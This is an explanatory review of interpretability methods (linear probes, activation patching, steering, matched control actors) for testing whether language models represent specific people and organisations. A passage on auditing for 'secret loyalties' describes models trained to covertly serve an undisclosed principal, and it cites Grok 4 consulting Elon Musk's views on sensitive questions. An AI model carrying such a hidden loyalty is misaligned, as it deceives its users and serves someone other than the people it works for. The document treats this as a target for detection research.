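# Probing language models for internal representations of specific actors

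## What it means for a language model to represent a particular person or organisation

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. To do this well, it has to learn a good deal about particular people, companies, parties and states. Researchers can record the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, then test whether they contain information specific to one of these actors and whether that information affects the output. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their results. Researchers do it partly to explain why a model gets a fact right or wrong and, more recently, to find out whether a model favours particular actors.

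Given the question "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?", a reasonably good model continues with "Michelle". Some process between the input and the output has to connect the two names, and researchers have worked out a fair part of it.

### From the name to the answer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, before the model receives it. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found that names in a standard test set had a median of three tokens, and 87% had two or more. "Mandelbrot", for example, becomes "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". No single token identifies Mandelbrot, so the model has to combine them before it can retrieve anything about him.

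A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model updates that vector once. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Qwen2.5-7B, which comes up often in this research, has 28 layers. At the first layer the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it holds the prediction of the next one.

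Two kinds of component do the updating. Attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. Leaving out some technical details, the vector x at layer ℓ is

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is what the attention heads add and m(ℓ) is what the MLP block adds. An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, treat a neuron as a pair of vectors: one detects a pattern in the residual stream, and the other writes an output back to it. The numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position are its activations there.

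Attention only draws on current and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the only one that can combine information from the whole name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that early attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 models merge the name into its last token. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues searched for the neuron that responds most consistently to each of 200 well-known people, places and other things. For 99% of them, it was in the first six layers. Obama's was in layer 2 and remained the top candidate under most misspellings and rephrasings of his name, which suggests that the activations by this point represent who he is and not just how his name is written. Yona and colleagues found early-layer candidates in all seven models they tried, but the evidence that such neurons affect the output was much the strongest in Qwen2.5-7B. The sample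 also includes only six organisations, three of which are rock bands.

Morand and colleagues tested how much of an actor's identity is held at the last token of the name. They fed the activation from that token back into the model with a learned prompt and no other text, then checked whether the model could reproduce the whole name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so models do seem to treat names differently from other strings. Restoring the original text raised the rate for one model, Phi-2, from 64% to 93%, evidently because some of the name remains in the earlier tokens, where the model can look it up again. How often a name occurs in a large training corpus mattered more than how many tokens it has, so the names of obscure actors are harder to recover.

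*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of what happens next. It tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, both old and small by now, each on about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. The early MLP blocks added associated facts to the vector at the last token of the subject's name. When the researchers translated that vector into its 50 closest vocabulary words, close to half were words that Wikipedia passages connect with the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the list included "NFL" and "retired". Switching off the early MLP blocks in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

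Meanwhile, the relation (here, "spouse of") is passed to the final token of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer. Attention heads in the later layers then extract the matching fact. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the final position. That word had ranked about thousandth on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were selecting it rather than copying the vector's top word. Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. On this account, the vector at "Obama" would hold Hawaii, the presidency and Michelle all at once, and the word "spouse" determines which of them the model retrieves.

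The sequence of steps probably carries over to newer models better than the split of those steps between attention and MLP layers. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and confirmed the importance of early MLP blocks in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more. However, one way of cutting out attention in those models barely changed the result, and the effect appeared only with a blunter intervention. The finding is also slightly at odds with the MLP neurons that Yona and colleagues located in Qwen. Both could be true, since a neuron may respond to a name that attention has already assembled, but the two studies used different measures and models of different sizes.

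### Directions in activation space

An activation vector with a few thousand numbers is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode properties of the input as directions: how far an activation lies along the "politician" arrow tells you how strongly the model registers a politician. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as a sum,

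h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept present in the input. Inputs that share many concepts end up close together, so that, in the example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), different cats form a cluster. Obama's activation might then be roughly "politician" plus "American" plus "Democrat" plus something that is his alone. The hypothesis does not settle whether that last term exists as a separate arrow, or whether the combination of shared properties is enough to single him out.

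Most methods for finding representations of actors rely on the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false because transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, represent some features in other ways, such as by arranging the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is close to unfalsifiable. Lee and colleagues propose treating any claim of linear representation as meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

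A probe's accuracy can depend on which feature it is trained to detect. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. The survey lists work that found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives, who are mentioned together less often in training text. Finding a clear direction for a company would therefore not guarantee a linear relation between the company and its chief executive.

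Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, count a concept as linear if a linear probe predicts it accurately and a more flexible probe does no better. They prompted three open models to write statements as each of 552 American lawmakers, then predicted each lawmaker's position on the liberal–conservative scale from the activations of single attention heads. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the best linear probe reached a rank correlation of 0.854 with the true positions, and the best non-linear probe reached 0.855. This is good evidence that the model represents ideology as a direction in its activations, but weaker evidence about how it represents individual lawmakers, because those with similar voting records get similar scores.

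### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model represents Obama" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted in support of another.

- Recognition: the activations distinguish a familiar name from an unfamiliar one.
- Identity: the activations carry which actor the name refers to.
- Use: that identity changes what the model outputs.
- Special weight: the actor counts for more in the model's decisions than comparable actors do.

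Ferrando and colleagues found one direction that is active when the model can recall facts about a name and another that is active when it cannot. The "known" direction responds to LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*, so a researcher can use it to learn that the model recognises a name, but not who or what the name refers to.

A language model's internal signals can mark a name as known even when the model has little or no information about the person. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer because the name was unknown. When the researchers artificially raised the internal signals for a known answer, it named a sport more or less at random, in one case chess. A milder version happens without intervention.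 When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one he did not write, and the same signals were weakly active. The model had his field right, so it represented part of his identity, but it recognised his name without having enough information to answer correctly.

A model might represent an identity without flagging the name as familiar, so it would be a mistake to assume that each claim requires the one before it. In Gemma 2, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the "unknown" direction, whereas the Obama neuron in Qwen still responds to most misspellings. These results come from different models and different names, so they can't be combined directly, but they leave that possibility open.

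*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of a model representing an identity without using it. Agarwal copied activations between runs on paired prompts, such as "the capital of France" and "the capital of Japan". In the early and middle layers, copying at the country token switched the answer in 90–100% of cases, while copying at the final token in early layers switched it in about 2.4%. In late layers, copying switched the answer in 88–97% of cases at the final token and 2–4% at the country token. So for much of the network's depth, the identity is present at the name but does not yet control the position that produces the answer. This is a delay rather than a lasting failure, and the tests covered countries, verbs, nouns and chemical elements, but no people. An identity could also go unused throughout, for example if a prompt mentions Obama in passing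 and then asks for five miles in kilometres.

The spouse question shows that a model can use its representation of a person without giving that person special weight. If Obama were replaced with another politician, the same mechanism should return that politician's spouse. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the model similarly adopts each lawmaker's slant when asked, without favouring any of them.

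A model gives an actor special weight if the actor influences its behaviour more than other actors would in the same situation. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls this "special action-guiding status relative to controls". It gives the real-world example of Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended. The agenda acknowledges that loyalty may be difficult to distinguish from ordinary knowledge of an actor, and this seems to be the central problem. A model has seen far more text about Musk than about most executives, so a strong internal response to his name could reflect only that.

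### What each method can support

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a label from activations. It can provide evidence of recognition or identity, because it shows that the information can be read from the activations. Activation patching and ablation provide evidence about use. Activation patching, the copying procedure that Agarwal used, tests whether replacing an activation changes the output. Ablation removes or suppresses part of an activation to see what the model can no longer do, which shows whether the model needed that part.

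Steering adds a direction d to an activation x, giving x + αd, where α sets the strength. It can show that the direction changes the output, but it is weaker evidence than patching or ablation that the model uses the direction, since a large enough addition may produce effects that never arise on their own. Ferrando and colleagues got Gemma 2 2B to refuse almost every question by steering with the "unknown" direction, but they used strengths around twice the size of the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues also needed interventions that were strong compared with the natural activations.

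Researchers cannot conclude from any of these methods that a model gives an actor special weight until they repeat the method on comparable actors, in situations where the actor being tested has something to gain or lose.

The evidence needed depends on the purpose. Explaining a factual answer, or an error like the Karpathy one, requires showing that the model uses the representation. An audit for bias can start with less. The probes that Kim and colleagues trained only on lawmakers also predicted the slant of news outlets, with a correlation of about 0.8 in Llama-2-7b-chat, and could track the slant of an essay token by token as a model wrote it. These results don't show whether that slant harms or helps anyone in particular. Checking for a hidden loyalty, which someone has deliberately trained into a model to serve an undisclosed principal, requires especially strong evidence. *AIs with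 Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have an advantage here because such a loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives them something definite to search for.

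## Choosing comparison actors and checking that the model knows the name

A study starts by choosing actors to compare the target with and checking that the model knows them. Otherwise, a linear probe could distinguish mentions of one politician from mentions of other people nearly perfectly for the wrong reason. If the politician is famous and the others are not, the probe may have learned to detect fame. If the model barely knows the politician, the probe has little to learn except the spelling of the name.

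A probe meant to detect whether a model knows a name may partly be detecting how the name is spelled. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) compares the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities with 240 invented names. Probes on the activations of four models distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.859 to 0.934. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random real name above a random invented one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A classifier that used only the letters reached 0.786, well over half of the way from guessing to the best probe's score.

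### Matched controls

A matched control is a comparison actor who differs from the target only in the property being tested. No two people are that similar, so researchers match on the properties most likely to confound the probe's results. For a politician, these are role, fame, politics and the number of tokens in the name. Token count matters because tokenizers split rare names into more pieces, as *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so a high count can be a sign that the actor is obscure.

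Fame is harder to match. Wikipedia pageviews are a common stand-in, but they measure what people read, which may differ from the text a model has seen. In Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, Brzezinka found that the probe's score rose with a name's Polish pageviews (a rank correlation of 0.57). In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the correlation was only about 0.1. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, so the training text seems to matter more than model size. It seems sensible to use pageviews to list candidates, then check each one in the model under study.

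Invented names show what result a method gives when there is nothing to recognise. They have to look real without belonging to anyone. Brzezinka built grammatically valid Polish names, searched Wikipedia to confirm that nobody there had them, and kept a set that was barely distinguishable from the real names by token count alone. For organisations and titles, a suitable method is the one in *PhantomBench* (2026), which extracts common two- and three-word patterns from real names and combines them with other terms, producing names like "Methods in Intelligent Human".

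Recombining parts of famous names is riskier. The forum post *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features* describes a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that responds to many familiar two-token names. The post uses the model's weights to list pairs that should activate the neuron strongly. The list includes "Elizabeth Warren" and "Harry Potter", but also "Marshall Kong" and "Serge Johnson". The author judged at least half of the pairs to be real, and found that a famous surname tends to appear with about five wrong first names. An invented politician with a famous surname could therefore register as familiar in the early layers.

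### Shared names, aliases and prompts

Several people can share a name, and one person can have several names. Both affect how much a model learns about an actor. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, cite earlier work by Li in which common East Asian surnames roughly halved the recognition of researchers. Someone called Wei Zhang is thus a poor match for an equally prominent person with a rare name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separately counts how often the training text mentions an actor under any name and how often it uses one exact form. Joe Biden is mentioned often, and "Joe Biden" is a common form of his name, but "Joseph Robinette Biden Jr." is rare. The simplest policy is to use the ordinary first name and surname for the target and all controls, and to keep aliases for testing the finished probe.

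A prompt often needs a short description to pick out the right person, and the description can give away the answer. Li and Shi allow only role, affiliation and field, and never mention a person's works. They tested whether this is strict enough with 80 people whom OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists as authors. All 80 had the same description, and on average only 9% of models recognised them, so the description alone did little to raise scores. They also tried adding the name of a creator's best-known product to the prompt. This raised recognition scores under an earlier scoring rule, but only because the models repeated information from the prompt. Once the scoring ignored repetition, the average change across 11 people was −0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

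For probes, the position of the description also matters, because a description can affect the activations at a name only if it comes before the name. In "the Massachusetts senator Elizabeth Warren", for example, a probe at "Warren" might be picking up information from "Massachusetts". When a name mostly refers to one actor, neutral text before it, such as "This document describes", is enough. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) used this phrase because activations at the very start of a text can be unrepresentative. A name like Michael Jordan, shared by a basketball player and a well-known computer scientist, needs a description before it. The same description should then precede the control names wherever it is true of them.

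### A control set for Elizabeth Warren

Take Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator for Massachusetts who entered the Senate in January 2013 and ran for president in 2020. A small control set might look like this:

| Comparison | In common with Warren | If the probe responds to both, it may be reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amy Klobuchar | Democratic senator, woman, ran for president in 2020 | Prominent Democratic women |
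| Tammy Baldwin | Democratic senator, woman, entered the Senate the same month; less famous | Party, role or gender, whatever the level of fame |
| Ted Cruz | Senator, entered the same month, ran for president in 2016; Republican | Prominent senators of either party |
| Deb Fischer | Senator, woman, entered the same month; Republican and less famous | Senators or women in politics |
| Earl Warren | Surname; a former chief justice | The word "Warren" |
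| An invented senator | First name and number of tokens | The first name or the surrounding text |

None of these people is a perfect match. Klobuchar is more moderate than Warren, and her surname probably takes more tokens. Bernie Sanders is closer in politics and fame, but he is a man and sits as an independent. If all the controls were men, the probe could succeed by detecting gender. These differences are why it helps to use several controls, each mismatched in a different way. A real study would ideally have several people in each row so that one person's peculiarities don't decide the result. Scores based on voting records, like those Kim and colleagues used, can help match people on politics.

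To check that the model can supply facts about each senator, the researcher could describe Warren as "a US senator from Massachusetts" and ask for other facts about her. Mentioning her teaching of bankruptcy law at Harvard or her part in setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would count, but repeating that she represents Massachusetts would not, because the prompt already includes it.

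### Features for known and unknown names

It is also possible to look for recognition inside the model. Ferrando and colleagues found their "known" and "unknown" directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where x is the activation, each d is a direction, each a is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of active directions, so most of the a's are zero for any one input. The hope is that each direction, usually called a feature, then corresponds to something a person can recognise.

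The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete facts about them. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded everything in between. A model can guess some facts correctly, so the labels are a bit noisy. For each feature, they then computed a separation score,

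s = f(known) − f(unknown),

where f is the share of names in each group on which the feature is active. For the "unknown" feature they reversed the subtraction. They looked for features that worked on all four types of name, so they ranked each feature by its worst score across the types and kept the best. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores peaked around layer 9. As a further check, they tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more active on these while the "known" features were less so.

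The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected refusals in the chat model. Steering with the "unknown" direction caused the near-universal refusals in Gemma 2 2B, including a refusal to give LeBron James's birthplace. Steering with the "known" direction lowered refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the chat model normally declined to say when Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, was born. After steering, it answered that he was a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

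A separate test removed the "unknown" direction instead of adding it. The researchers edited every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along that direction:

W_new = W − W dᵀd,

where d is a row vector of length 1. Refusals fell by a large amount. This seems better evidence than steering that the model normally relies on the direction when it refuses, because the edit does not push the activations to unnatural sizes. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

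The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma 2 2B, the later attention heads that carry facts from a name to the answer attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at the last token of a name reduced that attention, even for known names, and adding the "known" direction increased it. So an unfamiliar name may both lead to a refusal and make the model less able to retrieve facts about it.

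Brzezinka repeated the steering test on Gemma-4-12B, a newer model, with Polish athletes. This time, the direction was the average activation for well-known athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals on the obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, and the model then fluently invented biographies. The steering vectors were much smaller than in the Gemma 2 experiments, at about 39% and 13% of the length of the activation vector, though Brzezinka applied them at every token position. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and often made the output nonsensical. The main weaknesses are that each group had only 42 athletes and that Brzezinka used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it.

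### Refusal as a default

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the Batkin and Karpathy examples, reached a similar conclusion by tracing connections between features. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model refuses by default because a circuit that is normally on makes it say it lacks the information to answer. When the question is about a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress that circuit and the model answers. The same suppression seems to explain the Karpathy error.

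The two accounts are fairly consistent. In both, opposing signals for familiar and unfamiliar names influence whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues found that the signals exist before chat training, which suggests that chat training connects an existing familiarity signal to a new habit of refusing. Anthropic's account plausibly explains why this habit needs no specific trigger.

The results for the two models differ on which signal has the stronger effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" direction was enough to cause refusals, but the "known" direction did little to prevent them. In Claude, the "known answer" features were enough to produce the invented sports in the Batkin example, but activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. This could reflect differences between the models or between the methods, and nobody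 appears to have run both methods on the same model.

Counting refusals is a poor way to decide which actors a model knows, because a model that never refuses may still represent familiar and unfamiliar names differently. In an earlier paper on the Bielik models, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka found activations that separated familiar from invented names almost perfectly, but only two of the models' 2,520 answers were "I don't know". Gemma-4-12B does refuse, in 52–64% of answers about real people but only 3% of answers about cities. This pattern looks more like caution about biographies than a measure of knowledge.

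### Measuring how much a model knows

Asking the model directly whether it knows someone is not much better. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognised better. The resulting rankings matched general fame quite well, but a model's ranking barely correlated with what that model could recall. It is safer to ask the model for facts about the person and check them.

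Li and Shi's measure, NameRank, does this with one open-ended question per actor, put to 36 models. A judge, itself a language model, compares each answer with a reference profile. It gives credit only if the answer contains at least one specific fact that is correct, hard to guess and absent from the prompt. The score is the share of models that pass:

NameRank(e) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₃₆) / 36,

where e is the actor and each r is 1 if that model recognised the actor and 0 if it did not. An open question avoids penalising a model that knows plenty about someone but not the one fact a quiz happens to ask for. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so the judge seems to be good at rejecting fluent nonsense.

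NameRank also shows that matching actors by role alone can work badly. The AI company Perplexity scored 0.89, while its co-founders Aravind Srinivas and Johnny Ho scored 0.75 and 0.28. An executive can therefore be a poor substitute for a company, and two founders of the same company can be poor controls for each other.

NameRank is less useful for politicians. The five in Li and Shi's language comparison averaged 0.90 with English prompts, close to the maximum, so it would be hard to rank well-known senators with this measure. The score is also an average over 36 models, so it is little guide to the particular model a researcher wants to probe. The researcher can easily reuse the question and the judging rules, but should apply them to that one model and ask several questions about each actor.

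KEEN, which Gottesman and Geva introduced in 2024, predicts how much a model knows without generating an answer. It takes the activations at the last token of a name from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the model, then rescales and averages them into a vector z. The prediction is

f(z) = σ(θ · z),

where θ is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Gottesman and Geva trained it to predict the share of questions about each name that the model would answer correctly, with about five questions per name. On names it had not seen, the predictions had a correlation of 0.58–0.68 with actual accuracy. Wikipedia pageviews managed only 0.25–0.32, which is another reason not to match controls on pageviews alone.

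The tests used older models (GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna), so the numbers may not apply to current ones. KEEN can also miss a drop in accuracy. When the researchers trained LLaMA 2 7B on Wikipedia text about one subject, its accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their KEEN scores hardly moved. Perhaps the information was still in the activations but the model could no longer use it.

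Brzezinka's familiarity probe resembles KEEN but is trained to distinguish popular real names from invented ones. It therefore measures whether a name seems real and well known, which may have little to do with how many facts the model can recall. In Bielik-11B, familiarity and recall rose together, with correct answers increasing from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of names to 68% for the most-viewed tenth. In Qwen3-14B, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.859, even though the model gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real names. A researcher who relied on the probe would wrongly conclude that Qwen3 was suitable for a study of Polish public figures.

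Checked answers from the model under study are probably the best guide for choosing actors. KEEN or a familiarity probe can help to screen a long list, or to match controls more closely once they have passed the answer check.

### Familiarity is not identity

Even a perfect measure of familiarity would not show that a model represents Warren in particular. The "known" feature responds to films and cities as well as to people. A KEEN score reflects only how many questions about someone the model gets right, so two very different senators can both score 0.6.

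An identity probe can still end up detecting familiarity if the controls are poor. If Warren is the only senator in the set whom the model knows well, the "known" direction will pick her out almost every time, and a probe could use it to reach near-perfect accuracy. Researchers can check for this by trying to separate Warren from her controls with the familiarity score alone. If that works, the controls are not well enough matched, and the researchers should replace them before training the identity probe.

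## Training a linear probe for an actor

Once the controls are well matched, the researcher has to decide what the probe should predict. An identity probe predicts whether a passage is about a particular actor, such as Elizabeth Warren. An attribute probe estimates one of the actor's properties, such as how liberal or conservative Warren is. The procedure is much the same for both. The researcher collects labelled prompts, records the model's activations, chooses a token position and a layer, fits the probe, and scores it on held-out data. The results support different conclusions, though, since a good ideology probe should give Warren and Bernie Sanders similar scores, whereas an identity probe should distinguish them.

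### Labelled prompts

For an identity probe, the researcher labels passages about Warren as 1 and passages about the control actors as 0. For an attribute probe, the labels come from an outside source, such as voting records.

Names in the prompts can affect what a probe learns. *C-QUERI* (2025) describes a text classifier that predicted the party of members of Congress from the questions they asked in hearings. Its accuracy jumped to 92% when the speakers' names stayed in the text. Names can stay in if the study is about what a model associates with them, but a researcher who wants to detect partisan language has to remove them. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes to predict an author's party from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, without telling the model who wrote them.

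The researcher also has to keep some data back for testing. For an attribute probe, this means keeping back all the data on some of the people. If Warren appears in both the training and the test data, the probe can do well by memorising her score. An identity probe for Warren needs her in both, so the researcher keeps back some of the passages about her instead, preferably from different sources. It also helps to keep back a few controls, to test whether the probe rejects politicians who weren't in the training data. Overlap can be a problem even in a large dataset. A few hundred people wrote the tweets in Tam's dataset, so a random split would put the same authors in both the training and the test data, and the probe might partly learn their individual styles.

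Passages about Warren will usually be rare. If they make up 1% of the training data, a probe can be 99% accurate by labeling every passage negative. A common remedy is to discard most of the negative examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) balances the two classes in this way for training but tests on all the data in their natural proportions. A balanced test set would understate how many false positives the probe produces in practice.

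### Token position and layer

Studies of what a model represents about a named actor usually use the last token of the name. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) does this for places and historical figures. In Pythia-2.8B, one of the models tested, 97% of these names span several tokens.

At that position, the model has not yet processed the rest of the sentence. So Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, gave the model each sentence twice and recorded the activation at the mention in the second copy, after the model had processed the whole sentence once. In Llama-2 7B, the activations for mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together before the first layer but clearly separate by layer 8.

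When a probe targets a property of a whole statement, it is often better to record activations at the end of the statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how models represent whether a statement is true by recording activations at the closing punctuation mark. At the last word, the activations sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

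A probe can also score every token in a passage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the formula for averaging the scores of a linear probe:

s = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n,

where w is the probe's weights, each x is the activation at one token, and n is the number of tokens. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in text, takes the highest token score instead. Averaging suits a passage that is about Warren throughout. The maximum is better at finding a single mention in a long document, but a longer document also gives the probe more chances to be wrong.

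The best layer depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Sakata and colleagues trained a linear identity probe on a large collection of named things. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, peaked at about 0.9 around layers 6–8 of the 32 in Llama-2 7B. Political attributes seem to become readable later. In Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, Tam's party probes were close to guessing in the first few layers and passed an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 14. This fits the account in which a model first assembles a name and then adds associated facts, but the two studies used different models and prompts, and Tam's involved no names.

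Trying every layer and reporting the best test score would overstate how well the probe works, since some layers will do well by luck. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer before testing. It used 270 academic texts written under assigned personas. The probe was trained and its layer chosen on 216 of them by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of those texts and testing on the rest. The probe was then tested once, at the chosen layer, on the remaining 54 texts.

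The layer where a probe scores best may be the wrong one for a later intervention. Tam's probe did best at the last layer, but a change made there has no later layers to pass through. Tam chose layer 18, where the signal was already stable and the model still had plenty of processing left.

### Fitting the probe

Logistic regression is the standard method for yes-or-no labels. It estimates the probability that a passage is about Warren as

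p = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the activation, w is a weight for each of its numbers, b is a constant, and σ, as in KEEN, keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weights w also define a direction in activation space. The computer looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is the label, 1 or 0. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. It matters a great deal here because an activation may contain 4,096 numbers. With only a few hundred examples, a probe with that many weights can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Researchers usually rescale each number in the activation first, using the mean and spread of the training data only.

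Difference of means is simpler. The direction is

d = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average activation for passages about Warren and μ₀ is the average for the controls. The score of a new passage is d · x. There is nothing to optimise, so the method works with few examples.

The two methods can give different directions even with perfect data. Marks and Tegmark explain why. Suppose the model has a "Warren" direction and a "banking" direction that partly overlap, and that passages of both classes vary in how much they discuss banking. Logistic regression will tilt its direction away from "banking" so that the topic interferes less with the classification. The tilted direction may be better for detecting Warren, but it is no longer the direction along which the model represents her. Difference of means doesn't tilt, provided the two classes discuss banking equally often. Marks and Tegmark also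 give a corrected version,

d′ = C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where C describes how the activations vary together within each class. This is the same as an old statistical method, linear discriminant analysis. They recommend the correction when new data will resemble the training data.

When the label is a number, such as an ideology score, the usual choice is ridge regression. It predicts y as θ · x and finds the weights θ that minimise

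Σ (y − θ · x)² + λ‖θ‖².

Again, the second part keeps the weights small.

The choice between logistic regression and difference of means matters more in some cases than in others. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports AxBench results for Gemma 2 2B in which difference of means and a trained probe both came within 0.01 of an AUROC of 0.937, ahead of the best method that used a sparse autoencoder, at 0.911. For Tam's tweets, logistic regression at layer 18 reached 0.935 in cross-validation, while difference of means reached only 0.715. Tweets differ in many ways unrelated to party, which is when tilting helps most. The advantage can reverse when the text changes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the two methods were nearly equal on medical questions except after one change in writing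 style, where difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.07 on average.

A probe can detect something accurately without giving a good direction for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the developer's instructions or the user's when the two conflicted. At their best layers, plain difference of means was right 81% of the time, logistic regression 92% and the corrected version 97%, with both outcomes weighted equally. Yet the directions were nearly unrelated, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Steering with the corrected direction increased how often the model followed the developer only from 13% to 16%, while an average of four logistic regression directions, each trained on one type of conflict, raised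 it to 53%. The researchers didn't try steering with plain difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark had found best for changing a model's output.

On this evidence, logistic regression is a sensible default for detecting an actor in texts similar to the training data. Difference of means is worth trying first when there are few examples, when the style of the texts will change, or when the researcher wants a direction for intervening on the model. Fitting both takes little effort.

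A small neural network can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) found that such probes beat the best linear probes by roughly 0.05–0.10 AUROC at judging whether a model's answers were correct. The researchers had at least 643,000 training examples per model, far more than most studies of actors could collect. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also points out that a multilayer probe can compute the target itself, so its success is weaker evidence of what the model represents. This limitation hardly matters if the only aim is to detect mentions of Warren.

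### Probing for the ideology of 552 lawmakers

Kim and colleagues trained the best-known attribute probe for named politicians. They used all 552 people associated with the 116th US Congress (2019 to 2021), including replacements, non-voting delegates and the president. The labels were DW-NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

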